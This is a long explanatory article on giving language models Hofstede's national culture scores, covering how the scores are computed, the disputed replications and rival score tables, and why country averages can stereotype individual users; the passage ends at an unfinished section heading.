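# Conditioning language models on Hofstede's cultural dimensions: what it achieves and how it can stereotype

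## Hofstede's country scores and how they reach a language model

Hofstede's cultural dimensions are six scales that describe how the values of whole countries differ. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede published the first four in 1980. Managers, consultants and psychologists have used them ever since, and AI researchers now use them too. A country's six scores make a short, ready-made description of its culture that a developer can give to a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants.

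Suppose a user in Japan asks an assistant whether to contradict her manager in a meeting. The developer wants advice that suits a Japanese workplace, so the model's standing instructions include Japan's Hofstede scores: power distance 54, individualism 46, masculinity 95, uncertainty avoidance 92, long-term orientation 88, indulgence 42. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) lists these scores for Japan. The user never sees the scores. Whether they improve the answer depends partly on what they measure.

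### Four dimensions from IBM, two from elsewhere

Between 1967 and 1973, IBM surveyed its employees around the world about their work and what they valued in it. Hofstede, who had founded the personnel research department of IBM Europe, analysed the answers. He recalls in BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* that he had more than 100,000 questionnaires from 40 countries and at first tried to compare individuals, as a psychologist would. After "a long struggle", he found that the data made much more sense when he compared countries' mean answers.

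The employees of one company are an odd sample of a nation, but Hofstede explained their advantage in *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013). He could compare people in the same seven occupational categories at the same employer, so nationality was the main remaining difference between them. Researchers call these matched samples.

Hofstede derived power distance, individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance from the IBM data. He added long-term orientation in the late 1980s, drawing on the work of Michael Harris Bond, who had used a questionnaire built around Chinese values. He added indulgence in 2010, after Michael Minkov analysed the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of nationally representative samples.

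| Dimension | Low end | High end | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | People question authority and want power spread more evenly | People with little power expect and accept that others have much more | 54 |
| Individualism | Collectivism: people belong from birth to close groups, which protect them in return for loyalty | Ties are loose, and people look after themselves and their immediate family | 46 |
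| Masculinity, or motivation towards achievement and success | Femininity: men and women alike should be modest and care about the quality of life | Men should be tough and pursue material success, women should be tender, and winning matters | 95 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | People tolerate ambiguous and unfamiliar situations | People feel threatened by them and want fixed habits and firm truths | 92 |
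| Long-term orientation | Short-term: the past is a moral compass, and keeping to it is good | The world is always changing, and people must prepare for the future | 88 |
| Indulgence | Restraint: life is hard, and duty is the normal state | People feel free to follow their impulses and enjoy life | 42 |

The everyday sense of these labels can mislead. According to Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture*, individualism does not mean egoism, and uncertainty avoidance has nothing to do with avoiding risk. A human reader can look up the definitions, but a model relies on the words it is given and the associations it has learned for them, so the choice of words matters a good deal.

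Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, turned the scores of five countries into phrases for a prompt. China's low uncertainty avoidance became "moderately risk-taking", a reading that Hofstede's site rules out. Japan became "moderately individualistic", although its score of 46 is on the collectivist side of the midpoint. This mismatch probably arose because more than one set of scores is in circulation. The Culture Factor, a consultancy formerly named Hofstede Insights, publishes its own set and revised the scores for individualism and long-term orientation in October 2023, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. It also renamed masculinity "motivation towards achievement and success" because the old name made some customers uncomfortable. It didn't change those scores, but nothing in the new label indicates to a model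 that the dimension concerns gender roles.

### The arithmetic behind a power distance score

Hofstede's current questionnaire, the Values Survey Module 2013 (VSM 2013), has 24 questions on values and attitudes, four for each dimension. Respondents answer on a scale from 1 to 5. For power distance, the wording in Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) comes to this:

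- Question 02: how important is it, in an ideal job, to have a boss you can respect? (1 = of utmost importance, 5 = of very little or none)
- Question 07: how important is it that your boss consults you on decisions about your work? (same scale)
- Question 20: how often, in your experience, are subordinates afraid to contradict their boss? (1 = never, 5 = always)
- Question 23: should organisations avoid at all cost a structure in which some subordinates have two bosses? (1 = strongly agree, 5 = strongly disagree)

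Researchers average the answers to each question over the whole sample. Writing m07 for the mean answer to question 07, and so on, the formula is:

power distance = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

The score rises when people care little about being consulted (a high number on question 07) and when they care a lot about having a boss they can respect (a low number on question 02). It also rises when people are more afraid of contradicting the boss and when they have a stronger wish for a single line of command.

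In an invented sample, the means are 2.5 on question 07, 1.8 on question 02, 3.2 on question 20 and 2.9 on question 23. The first term is 35 × (2.5 − 1.8) = 24.5 and the second is 25 × (3.2 − 2.9) = 7.5, so the score is 32 + C.

C is a constant that the researcher chooses. Luther and Brown (2025), for instance, chose constants in *The American Ghost in the Machine* that bring the midpoint of each dimension to 50. The invented sample scores 32 with C = 0 and 62 with C = 30, even though the answers are the same. A second sample that differs only on question 20, with a mean of 3.6, scores 42 + C. If both samples use the same C, their scores differ by 10 points whatever value C takes, and only this difference is informative here.

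The range of 0 to 100 is also a convention. The Culture Factor says a country score is meaningless without comparison. According to Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix*, replication studies put Malaysia and Slovakia at 104 on power distance and Greece at 112 on uncertainty avoidance, and in 2014 the data's maintainers lowered such scores to 100 or slightly less for users who wanted a tidy scale.

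Japan's power distance score of 54 is well below those of China (80), India (77) and France (68), and above those of the United States (40) and Germany (35), among the nine countries that Zhong and colleagues tabulate. The same score therefore supports advising someone to be more deferential in Japan than in Chicago, or less deferential than in Paris. A prompt that contains only Japan's profile leaves the choice of comparison to the model.

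The score also doesn't fully address the user's problem. Question 20 comes close to what she asked, but it records how often people see subordinates afraid to speak up. Even in a country where that fear is common, a well-judged objection might help someone's career.

Even differences between samples can mislead if the samples are not matched. Hofstede's example was a 2012 report by Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa, who had given an earlier version of the questionnaire to 329 students from seven Arab societies at the University of Sharjah. They compared the results with the published scores for the Arabic-speaking region, which were based on 141 IBM employees from around 1970, and were surprised that the two did not agree. Hofstede replied that the samples were not comparable and that agreement would have been surprising. He wrote that new samples usually reproduce the differences between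 countries, but that nobody should expect them to reproduce the published scores.

A language model's questionnaire answers are a more unusual sample than those of any group of students. The questionnaires do not match either. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) note in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* that the country data come from the original questionnaire, not from any of its revisions. These problems remain even if the published differences between countries are correct, which later surveys dispute.

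### How a profile changes what a model writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, prompt and activations. Training sets the weights, which are billions of numbers that store what the model has learned. The prompt is the text the model has to continue, including the user's message and the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt. Activations are long lists of intermediate numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes the prompt, and the last of these determine the probabilities.

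A developer can intervene at any of these points, and doing so with cultural information is called conditioning. For the user in Japan, the easiest way is to add text to the system prompt. In score prompting, the developer includes the six scores, as numbers or in words. In country-name prompting, which many papers call cultural prompting, the developer only tells the model to answer as a person from Japan would. A second way is to train the model further on text that reflects Japanese norms, which changes the weights. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (2024), a survey of the field, calls this in-weight adaptation and warns that a model can lose earlier abilities as it acquires new ones. A third way is to add a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations while the model runs, which changes neither the weights nor the prompt.

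Prompting can only draw on what a model learned in training. If the model learned little about Japanese offices, giving it Japan's six Hofstede scores will not supply the missing knowledge. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer training over prompting.

### Input, training guide and yardstick

In papers, describing a model as "based on Hofstede" can mean that the model receives the country scores as input, that the scores guided the creation of its training data, or that researchers compared its answers with the scores. Success in one of these uses is not evidence of success in the others.

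The opening case uses the scores as input. In *Don't Box Me In*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate version that needs no extra training. Their system starts with a pool of country profiles, each a list of six scores. At every turn of a conversation, a language model judges which countries' profiles best fit the way the person is talking. The system gives each of those countries a weight, averages their scores, and blends the average with a separate estimate of the person's style taken directly from the dialogue. For example, the United States scores 40 on power distance and Japan scores 54. If their weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 54 = 45.6. If the style estimate is 30 and the two parts count equally, the power distance score that guides the reply is 37.8.

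This avoids giving a person one fixed national label but still relies on national profiles. In the paper's example, someone who stresses personal autonomy and direct decisions moves the mixture towards profiles such as that of the United States, so a plain-spoken user in Osaka would count as partly American.

Liu and colleagues used the scores to guide the creation of training data. They had a large model play both characters in everyday social scenes set in five countries. Its instructions included the country's Hofstede profile, put into words, and a description drawn from a second map of world values. Another model filtered the resulting conversations, and the researchers trained smaller models on those that remained, 69 in Japan's case. The smaller models were never given Hofstede scores, so the profile could influence them only through the behaviour of the invented characters, which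 would make a mistake in the profile hard to trace.

Luther and Brown used the scores only for evaluation. They put the VSM 2013 questions to eight models, with and without an instruction naming a country, calculated six scores from the answers, and added up the distances from that country's published scores. A smaller total counts as better cultural alignment, meaning closeness between a model's answers and those of a human population. However, the total depends on the constant C. Zhong and colleagues instead measured how far apart a model's answers lie when it plays people of nine nationalities, and compared that spread with the spread among the real countries. C cancels out in this comparison, so it is a sounder use of a relative scale, although a model could get the spread right and still put the countries in the wrong order.

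Hofstede's dimensions can also be measured without his questionnaire. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) describes a method that collects claims from the debate website Kialo and scores each from −2 to +2 on every dimension, according to what agreeing with the claim implies. For example, agreeing that countries should invest in renewable energy counts towards long-term orientation. The results depend on whether those scores are right.

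Some combinations of these roles prove little. If a prompt contains Japan's scores and the researcher checks the answers against the same scores, a good result shows only that the model can follow a description, not that its answers resemble those of Japanese people. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their models against individual responses from the World Values Survey.

### What supporters hope for and critics fear

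Supporters cite the finding that many models by default express the values of Western, educated and fairly rich societies, which serves much of the world badly. They hope that a profile will give users elsewhere advice that fits their workplaces and families. Adding a few lines to a system prompt also costs almost nothing, whereas Luther and Brown point out that many developers could not train a separate model for each culture.

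Critics fear that the assistant will treat the user in Japan as typical of her country and advise her to stay silent when her own manager wants to hear objections. Hofstede himself called it "a common error" to apply national dimensions to individuals. Dai and colleagues add that a fixed label cannot capture how people are influenced by several cultures and change how they speak to suit the situation.

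## Survey evidence on whether the country scores are right

Some of the six scores in the Japanese user's prompt are better supported than others. Large surveys repeatedly find that countries differ in individualism, but newer data no longer show the 45-point gap that Hofstede found between Japan and the United States. Masculinity and uncertainty avoidance, on which Japan has its most extreme scores, have mostly not replicated outside IBM.

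### Can IBM's staff represent nations?

Brendan McSweeney, a British management scholar, attacked the scores in a well-known 2002 paper, *Hofstede's model of national cultural differences and their consequences*. He objected that the employees of one company cannot represent a nation, that some of the national samples were very small, and that Hofstede assumed each country has a single culture shared by its people.

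Some of Hofstede's samples were small. *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) reports that in 1980 he included a country if it had at least eight respondents in at least four of seven occupational categories. In principle, 32 people were enough. Ten countries he added in 2001 had between 56 and 132 respondents each.

They also point to a problem that matching by occupation does not solve. IBM's respondents were largely educated and middle class, which is close to the average in France but puts them in roughly the top 5% of society in India. A French engineer is therefore more typical of France than an Indian engineer is of India, even though they have the same job.

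Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, replied to McSweeney that he had measured differences between nations, which any equivalent samples could reveal. He agreed that nations are not the best units for studying culture, but said they are usually the only ones available. He complained mainly that McSweeney had ignored the checks against outside data, which fill most of the 1980 book.

Hofstede put some of the IBM questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries at a business school in Lausanne. They worked for many organisations and all answered in English, whereas IBM had translated its questionnaire. The main differences between countries appeared again, so neither IBM nor the translations can easily explain them. But managers on an international course are another select group, so this doesn't answer the point about India.

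Hofstede also relied on correlations between his scores and independent measures, including other surveys, income inequality and spending on foreign aid. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1, and the further it is from 0, the more closely two measures move together. He counted about 90 significant correlations in 1980 and more than 400 by 2001.

The count of correlations is less impressive than it seems, because it omits how many correlations researchers tried. Many national indicators also rise with wealth, so a score that separates rich countries from poor ones will correlate with many of them. Hofstede also conceded that replications usually confirm most of the dimensions but not all, and that different replications confirm different ones, which matters to anyone who copies all six scores.

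Hofstede was not concerned about whether the dimensions exist. He wrote that they are constructs, which researchers should drop once they stop explaining and predicting behaviour. McSweeney later argued for dropping them.

### A prediction about strikes

Hofstede illustrated masculinity with industrial disputes. He wrote that people in masculine countries such as the United States, Britain and Ireland think a good fight should settle a conflict, while the Dutch, Swedes and Danes prefer to negotiate. McSweeney, Brown and Iliopoulou (2016) tested this claim in *Claiming Too Much, Delivering Too Little*, using working days lost to labour disputes per 1,000 employees between 1996 and 2005.

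Denmark had the most disputes of the six. It lost 296 days a year in the first half of the period, against 91 in Ireland, 61 in the United States and 21 in Britain. Sweden and the Netherlands fit the prediction in those years, with 9 and 4 days, but Sweden's figure then rose to 34, higher than in all three masculine countries. The three masculine countries all had more disputes than the three feminine ones only in 1996.

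McSweeney and his co-authors then widened the sample to sixteen countries, eight masculine and eight feminine. Japan, the most masculine, lost about one day per 1,000 employees a year to disputes in the first period and none in the second. Spain, a feminine country, lost 182 and 189. In both periods, five of the eight countries with the most disputes were feminine, which is slightly contrary to the prediction. Power distance did not predict disputes any better. Hofstede had associated a small power distance with consensus, but Denmark, which has one of the smallest, did not fit that pattern.

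Strikes are an imperfect measure of how people handle conflict, since they also depend on the law and the strength of unions. McSweeney and colleagues attribute Britain's low strike figure partly to legislation that weakened its unions, and they accept that national culture may still have some influence. But their result counts against any simple rule for predicting behaviour from a score, and a model needs such a rule to turn a score into advice. If a model took Japan's masculinity score of 95 to mean a taste for open conflict, its account of Japanese labour relations would be badly wrong.

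### Which dimensions reappear in new surveys

The IBM data are more than 50 years old. Hofstede defended them by arguing that countries change in parallel. If every country becomes more individualist by the same amount, the differences between them stay the same.

The evidence is mixed. *Are Scores on Hofstede's Dimensions of National Culture Stable over Time?* rebuilt the dimensions from World Values Survey data for an older and a younger generation. Average levels had moved, for example towards individualism, but the differences between countries had changed much less. In *Improving national cultural indices using a longitudinal meta-analysis of Hofstede's dimensions*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2012) pooled 451 studies, with more than half a million people from 49 countries and regions, and calculated separate scores for different decades. They found that agreement with Hofstede's original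 scores weakens over time.

This decline should not have happened if countries had moved strictly in parallel. Part of it may reflect changes in who was surveyed, because the 451 studies cover many kinds of respondents and the mix may have changed between decades. Still, a developer who wants to describe people living now has little reason to prefer the oldest numbers.

Incoherence in the dimensions is a bigger problem than the age of the scores, because updating the scores cannot fix it. A dimension makes sense only if the answers to its questions vary together across countries. Minkov, Hofstede's former collaborator, tested this in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (2017), using a 2015 survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries. The researchers selected respondents by probability sampling, so the survey avoided the problem of relying on one company.

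Minkov found support for individualism, but also found that it needed better questions and a new index. Power distance seemed to be part of individualism, because countries with strong hierarchies also tend to be collectivist. Masculinity did not form a single scale. If it did, countries whose people care more about "masculine" goals should care less about "feminine" ones, but Minkov found that the two rise together. Hofstede's masculinity index also failed to predict how much people value achievement and competition, or how they view equality between men and women. Uncertainty avoidance lacked consistency too, and it did not predict a preference for a safe job, which is one of the most obvious things it should predict.

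In *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach*, Minkov and Kaasa (2020) asked about work goals and work-related stress. Hofstede had also asked about work, so this answered the possible objection that broader questions were bound to give different results. They used nationally representative samples from 47 countries, again with more than 50,000 people. The revised version of individualism replicated almost perfectly, and the revised long-term orientation also did well. Uncertainty avoidance and masculinity again failed to replicate, and Minkov and Kaasa concluded that both were accidents of the IBM data.

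One study does support Hofstede's scores for uncertainty avoidance. In 2014 Minkov and Hofstede himself published *A replication of Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance dimension across nationally representative samples*, which used the European Social Survey. Their new measure correlated with the original scores at 0.81 across 17 countries. FORRT's *Culture and Organizations*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this success and no other attempt, so it gives too favourable an impression. Europe is also the easier test, because answers to the questions may correlate with one another across 17 countries in and around Europe but not in Asia or Africa.

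Minkov is not neutral, since he offers a replacement for Hofstede's model and took part in both of the large failed replications. But he also co-wrote the successful one, and the failed ones covered far more countries. The two highest scores in Japan's profile therefore have the weakest support, and they are also the ones most likely to influence a model's output.

### Three sets of scores linked to Hofstede

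Three versions of the Hofstede scores are available today. The first, on a website maintained by Hofstede's son, Gert Jan, contains the dimensions and scores that Hofstede accepted in his lifetime. The Culture Factor publishes the second. The third is the revised Minkov-Hofstede model, which Minkov and his co-authors present in academic papers. The table follows Komisarof and Akaliyski's comparison.

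| | Hofstede's website | The Culture Factor | Revised Minkov-Hofstede model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Original scores, mainly from IBM | New scores that Minkov and Kaasa published in 2022 | The same new scores, on another scale |
| Power distance | Original scores | Original scores | Part of individualism |
| Masculinity | Original scores | Original scores under a new name | Removed |
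| Uncertainty avoidance | Original scores | Original scores | Removed |
| Long-term orientation | World Values Survey, 2005–2009 | Minkov and Kaasa's scores under the old name | Redefined as flexibility versus monumentalism |
| Indulgence | World Values Survey, 2005–2009 | Same scores as Hofstede's website | Left out |
| Individualism of Japan and the United States | 46 and 91 | 62 and 60 | 42 and 33, on a scale from −291 to 182 |

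The Culture Factor's version combines individualism scores that Hofstede never accepted with two dimensions that Minkov regards as artefacts, so neither side would defend it. It is easy to mistake for the original because four of its six columns have the same numbers.

### Japan and the United States change places

In the original table, Japan scores 46 on individualism and the United States 91. Since October 2023, The Culture Factor has put Japan at 62 and the United States at 60. The gap has shrunk from 45 points to 2, which matters more than the change of order. On the scale that Minkov and Kaasa used, the two countries are 9 points apart in a range of 473, so their order means little.

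The Culture Factor offers two possible reasons for the fall in the American score. Inequality has grown in the United States compared with countries such as Sweden and the Netherlands, and IBM's American sample was mostly white, whereas the newer sample reflects the census. If the second explanation is right, it supports McSweeney's complaint about relying on one company.

Gert Jan Hofstede rejects the new scores in *Launching new Hofstede culture comparison tool*. He writes that few observers would call Japan more individualistic than the United States. He also argues that the new index measures a different concept with different data, so it should not be grouped with his father's other dimensions or share a name with one of them.

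His appeal to what observers think is weak. Komisarof and Akaliyski list several other international indices of individualism or a similar concept, and most also place the two countries near each other. Even in the original data, Japan ranked slightly above the middle, at about 36th of 76 countries and regions. The idea that Japan is the opposite of America comes more from textbooks, and from influential psychological theories that contrast the two countries, than from Japan's score.

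That ranking also shows how easily a prompt can misdescribe a country. A developer who used the midpoint of the scale would call Japan "collectivist", while one who used the ranking would call it "slightly more individualist than most".

Gert Jan Hofstede's point about concepts is much stronger, because the surveys asked about quite different things. Geert Hofstede scored IBM employees as individualist if they cared about time for their private lives, freedom in how they did the job, and challenging work, and as collectivist if they cared about training, using their skills, and good physical conditions, such as ventilation and lighting. It is hard to see how physical conditions relate to loyalty to a group.

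*A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension* (Minkov, Dutt and colleagues, 2017) used seven pairs of statements for the 2015 survey. Respondents count as more individualist if they rarely follow religious rules, see fame as useless, dislike being a boss, or arrive exactly on time. Punctuality supposedly fits because it shows respect for people outside one's own group, but Minkov and his co-authors admitted that this link was "not strongly convincing".

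That survey supplied scores for 55 countries. For another 47, Minkov and Kaasa used three questions from the World Values Survey, on whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable. So a country's number in The Culture Factor's table may reflect views on fame and punctuality or on divorce, depending on which survey its score came from. The two sources also put different countries first, the Netherlands in one and Sweden in the other.

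Both versions also leave open which groups count. Komisarof and Akaliyski disagree about Japan. Akaliyski, who has worked with Minkov, finds the country far more individualist than people assume. Komisarof, an American who has spent 27 years there, finds it clearly more collectivist than the United States. Extended families have lost importance in Japan, which fits a high individualism score, but companies and student clubs can still demand strong loyalty and conformity. The Japanese user is asking about a company, so she could face a good deal of group pressure at work even if the new index rates her country as individualist.

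### A new index for 102 countries

Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues (2025), in *Individualism–Collectivism*, built an index to try to settle the matter. They used nationally representative data from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study for 102 countries and territories, which hold about 88% of the world's population. Minkov is one of the four authors, so this is not a fully independent check on his earlier work.

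*New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* (Harris, 2025, University of Sussex) reports that Japan and the United States score 2.2 points apart on a 100-point scale of individualism. Sweden is the most individualist country at 75.7, while Britain scores 69.4 and the United States 61.9. The US score is about level with Uruguay's 62 and below France's 65 in the Institute for Futures Studies' list in *Individualism*. The most collectivist countries are Bangladesh, Egypt and Myanmar.

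Akaliyski and his co-authors also estimated that Hofstede's data overstated individualism in English-speaking Western countries by an average of 27 points and collectivism in East Asia by 22. Both errors exaggerate the difference between the two regions.

The size of the error varies a great deal within each region, and some countries in other regions also have large errors. *Online Supplementary Materials (SOM) for “Individualism-Collectivism”* compares Hofstede's scores with an average of more recent measures in 37 countries. Against that average, Hofstede's individualism score is 40.6 points too high for the United States and 18.2 too high for Canada. It is 33.0 too low for South Korea and 18.3 too low for Japan. Hungary's score is 37.3 too high and Portugal's is 25.6 too low. A developer therefore can't repair the old table by adding 22 points to every East Asian country's score.

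An estimate of error in the country scores is only as reliable as the measure it treats as correct. The newer measures include Minkov's, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's, and those from GLOBE, a large international study of leadership. One reason to trust them is that they correlate with one another at 0.81 to 0.92, while Hofstede's scores correlate with them at only 0.70 to 0.79.

The new index also did better on the test that Hofstede himself had chosen. Akaliyski and his co-authors compared both sets of scores with 28 national indicators, using nearly the same countries each time, and the new index correlated more strongly with every indicator. For perceived freedom from corruption, the correlation was 0.87 with the new index and 0.69 with Hofstede's scores. For life expectancy, it was 0.80 and 0.52.

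### What the new questions take for granted

These results depend on a definition. For Akaliyski and his co-authors, individualism means personal freedom, tolerance of people who are different, and equal treatment whatever group someone belongs to. They built six subscales from survey questions:

- **Raising children:** whether people value independence and imagination in a child over obedience and religious faith.
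- **Traditional duties:** whether religion, making one's parents proud and caring for them in old age are less important to people.
- **Equality:** whether people reject the idea that men make better leaders or should come first when jobs are scarce, with similar questions on immigrants and on homosexual couples as parents.
- **Trust:** whether people trust strangers and foreigners about as much as their family and neighbours.
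- **Neighbours:** whether people accept homosexuals, immigrants and people of another race next door.
- **Life choices:** whether people find homosexuality, abortion, divorce, suicide, euthanasia and casual sex justifiable.

A single component accounts for 75% of the variation between countries in the six subscales, which makes them far more coherent than Minkov found masculinity to be. But this doesn't settle whether that component should be called individualism. Homosexuality comes up in three of the six subscales and religion in two, so a devout American who started her own business, relies on nobody and opposes abortion would pull her country's score towards collectivism, even though many Americans would call her a model individualist. Komisarof and Akaliyski describe a similar dispute over weak welfare states. Minkov treats them as a sign of collectivism because people must then rely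 on their families, while American conservatives treat them as a sign of self-reliance.

The index also correlates strongly with development, at 0.80 with GDP per person and 0.85 with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The researchers expect this because they argue that individualism grows where life is secure. For a developer, this means that conditioning a model on a country's new score may add little beyond conditioning it on the country's wealth and stability.

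In September 2026, Thomas Talhelm and colleagues published a study of 12,000 people in 100 cultures that made it clearer how much the results depend on the choice of questions. *Westerners are warm fuzzy collectivists, not competitive egoists* (Rutar, 2026) reports that Chinese participants in the study agreed more than Americans that winning is everything, averaging 3.5 against 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, although most cultural psychologists had expected the opposite. Americans agreed more than Chinese participants that their relationships matter more than their own accomplishments, by 4.6 to 3.7.

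In *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course*, a 2026 article on Springer Nature's Research Communities site, Talhelm and his co-authors call the error behind such surveys fundamental. Dolan (2026) explains in *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism* that researchers had confused warm feelings towards others with binding duties to them. This is why decades of surveys made Americans look as collectivist as people in China or Japan. The criticism doesn't apply directly to Akaliyski's index, which is based on questions about duties and norms much more than about warmth. But it is a reason not to treat the near-tie between Japan and the United States as final, since a survey mainly about obligations to colleagues and employers might separate them again.

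### Copying a table into a prompt

A developer who copies a table into a prompt has chosen one side of this dispute, often without knowing it. The system by Dai and colleagues averages country profiles according to how a person talks. Moving a speaker from a wholly American profile to a wholly Japanese one lowers individualism by 45 points with Hofstede's original table but raises it by 2 with The Culture Factor's. The same conversation could therefore lead to noticeably different replies, and the software wouldn't show why. The choice of table also matters to researchers who use one to evaluate models. A model that gives the two countries nearly equal individualism scores fails against the original table but passes against the newer one.

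It can be hard to find out which table a project used. The Culture Factor still offers its older scores in a separate version of its *Country Comparison tool*. A technical error brought an older set back to its main site in the first week of March 2025, so anyone who collected the data that week and labelled them "2025" has the wrong numbers. A table in a prompt or a paper should be given with its source, and preferably the date of the scores themselves.

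Some country scores are estimates rather than survey results. Hofstede's later lists include estimates by cultural experts, as do the scores for some of the 15 countries that The Culture Factor added to Minkov and Kaasa's 102. On Hofstede's website, striped bars mark what Gert Jan Hofstede calls his "guesstimates", and he advises "a healthy dose of skepticism" about them. Copying the numbers into a spreadsheet removes this marking, so the model receives a guess about an unsurveyed country in the same form as a score from thousands of interviews.

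Akaliyski and his co-authors also had to fill gaps, but they used a published method. Nine countries, including Egypt, Iran and Morocco, had no data on whether homosexual couples make good parents, so they predicted those answers from related ones. For ten of the 102 countries, they predicted the latest values from an earlier round of the survey. These estimates are probably much better than guesses, but they are weakest where a question was too sensitive to ask.

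The evidence supports leaving masculinity and uncertainty avoidance out of a prompt, especially for Japan, where they would dominate the profile. It also supports dropping the old individualism scores for any comparison between East Asia and the English-speaking countries. Replacing them with the new scores only partly solves the problem, because the prompt would still use the word "individualism" without explaining that the score now reflects views on divorce or punctuality.

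The newer surveys offer little help to the user who wonders whether to contradict her manager. The closest of Minkov's seven items is about whether people will argue with someone of their own rank. Power distance is the dimension that covers relations with managers, and The Culture Factor still publishes Hofstede's original score of 54 for it.

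## What a country average says about one person

Japan's power distance score of 54 describes the country, but the assistant has to advise one woman about one manager. Even if every score in the table is correct, an inference from a country's score to one person can be wrong.

### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring a fact about individuals from a relation or average that holds for groups. *Fashion founded on a flaw* (McSweeney, 2013) gives the example of a hung jury. The jury cannot reach a verdict only because its members have firmly made up their minds and disagree, so it would be wrong to infer from the jury's indecision that the jurors are indecisive.

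In the best-known demonstration with real data, published in 1950, the sociologist W. S. Robinson measured the correlation between illiteracy and foreign birth in the United States. Among individuals it was 0.12, so people born abroad were slightly more likely to be illiterate. Across states it was −0.53, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Both figures are correct, and they differ in sign because immigrants tended to settle in states where most people could already read.

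Hofstede insisted that "cultures are not king-size individuals". In *What did GLOBE really measure?*, Hofstede (2006) used his own indices to explain why. The IBM version of power distance combined three questions: which decision-making style employees preferred in a boss, which style their own boss had, and whether they saw employees as afraid to disagree with their managers. He grouped these questions because countries' average answers to them were correlated, even though individuals' answers were not. Knowing which style an employee preferred therefore did not help predict her boss's style or how much fear she saw around her.

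A single person therefore has no power distance score in Hofstede's sense, only answers to individual questions. Minkov and Hofstede wrote in 2011 that the dimensions are "meaningless as descriptors of individuals" (quoted on a lecture slide by McSweeney, 2013). Systems like that of Dai and colleagues blend country scores with an estimate of the user's own style on the same scales, but that estimate doesn't measure power distance as Hofstede defined it.

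For uncertainty avoidance, the relation between stress and the intention to stay in a job reverses between countries and individuals. The dimension's three IBM questions asked whether employees should ever break company rules, whether they meant to stay for more than five years, and how much stress they felt at work. Countries where employees reported more stress also tended to have more employees who meant to stay, but individuals who reported more stress were less likely to mean to stay. Hofstede concluded that stress and the intention to stay were alternative reactions to the same pressures in society.

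An invented example with 100 employees in each of two countries shows how this can happen:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed employees | 60 | 30 |
| Stressed employees who plan to stay | 30 (50%) | 6 (20%) |
| Calm employees | 40 | 70 |
| Calm employees who plan to stay | 32 (80%) | 35 (50%) |
| All employees who plan to stay | 62 | 41 |

Employees in Country A are more stressed on average than those in Country B, and more of them plan to stay in their jobs. Within each country, though, stressed employees are more likely to leave. A model given Japan's uncertainty avoidance score of 92 might predict that a stressed Japanese user wants to keep her job, even though her stress is a reason to suspect that she wants to leave.

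The revised model has the same difficulty. Minkov, Sokolov and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,500 Mongolians for *A Transposition of the Minkov-Hofstede Model of Culture to the Individual Level* (2023). Conformism, ascendancy and exclusionism together make up collectivism in comparisons between nations, but they were independent traits among the people surveyed. The three components of monumentalism did not form a single trait either.

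*The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research* observes that researchers have often overlooked warnings against inferring individual traits from country averages. Hofstede is partly to blame, since he mixed the two levels in his definitions and in discussing his results, according to the marketing scholars Paul Brewer and Sunil Venaik, whom McSweeney cites. High uncertainty avoidance, for instance, is usually defined as people feeling threatened by unfamiliar situations. A developer who pastes that definition into a prompt gives the model a description of a person, even though Hofstede's dimension describes countries.

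### How much people differ within a country

The developer could avoid this problem by replacing the dimensions with one attitude that an individual can have, such as readiness to contradict a manager. Each country has an average for that attitude too, and the average predicts a given citizen's attitude more accurately when the country's citizens are more alike.

To measure how well a country average predicts one person's answers, researchers split the variance, a measure of how widely answers spread, into differences between country averages and differences among people in the same country. Hofstede calculated that nationality accounted for only 4.2% of the variance in the IBM answers. McSweeney cites a review of cross-national research in which Daphna Oyserman and colleagues put the figure for individualism at 1.2%.

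Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, found a much larger share of variation between countries, using 558 studies based on Hofstede's questionnaire or a similar one. According to NC State, Kirkman's university, the share ranged from 16.6% for individualism to 20.8% for power distance, which still leaves about four-fifths of the variation within countries.

These estimates differ partly because they use different kinds of data. Taras and colleagues used sample averages as their data points. Averaging cancels out many of the differences between people, so their method makes nationality look more informative about individuals than it is. The IBM figure probably understates how informative nationality is, because it comes from single answers to single questions, and careless or confused answers count as differences within a country. For work values, 10% seems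 a reasonable guess, and 20% would be generous.

The share also depends on the topic. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025) used World Values Survey data to compare many areas of life. Country accounted for about 31% of the variance on questions about sexuality and 26% on religion, but only 9% on science and technology. The newer individualism scores rely partly on questions about sexuality, a subject on which nationality is unusually informative. Nationality may not be equally informative about how people behave in meetings.

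Country averages can still be reliable. If 10% of the variance lies between countries, a sample of 100 people in each is enough to separate two fairly different countries with confidence, because individual differences cancel out in the average. But an assistant is usually talking to one person, so there is no averaging to cancel them out.

### Two people drawn at random

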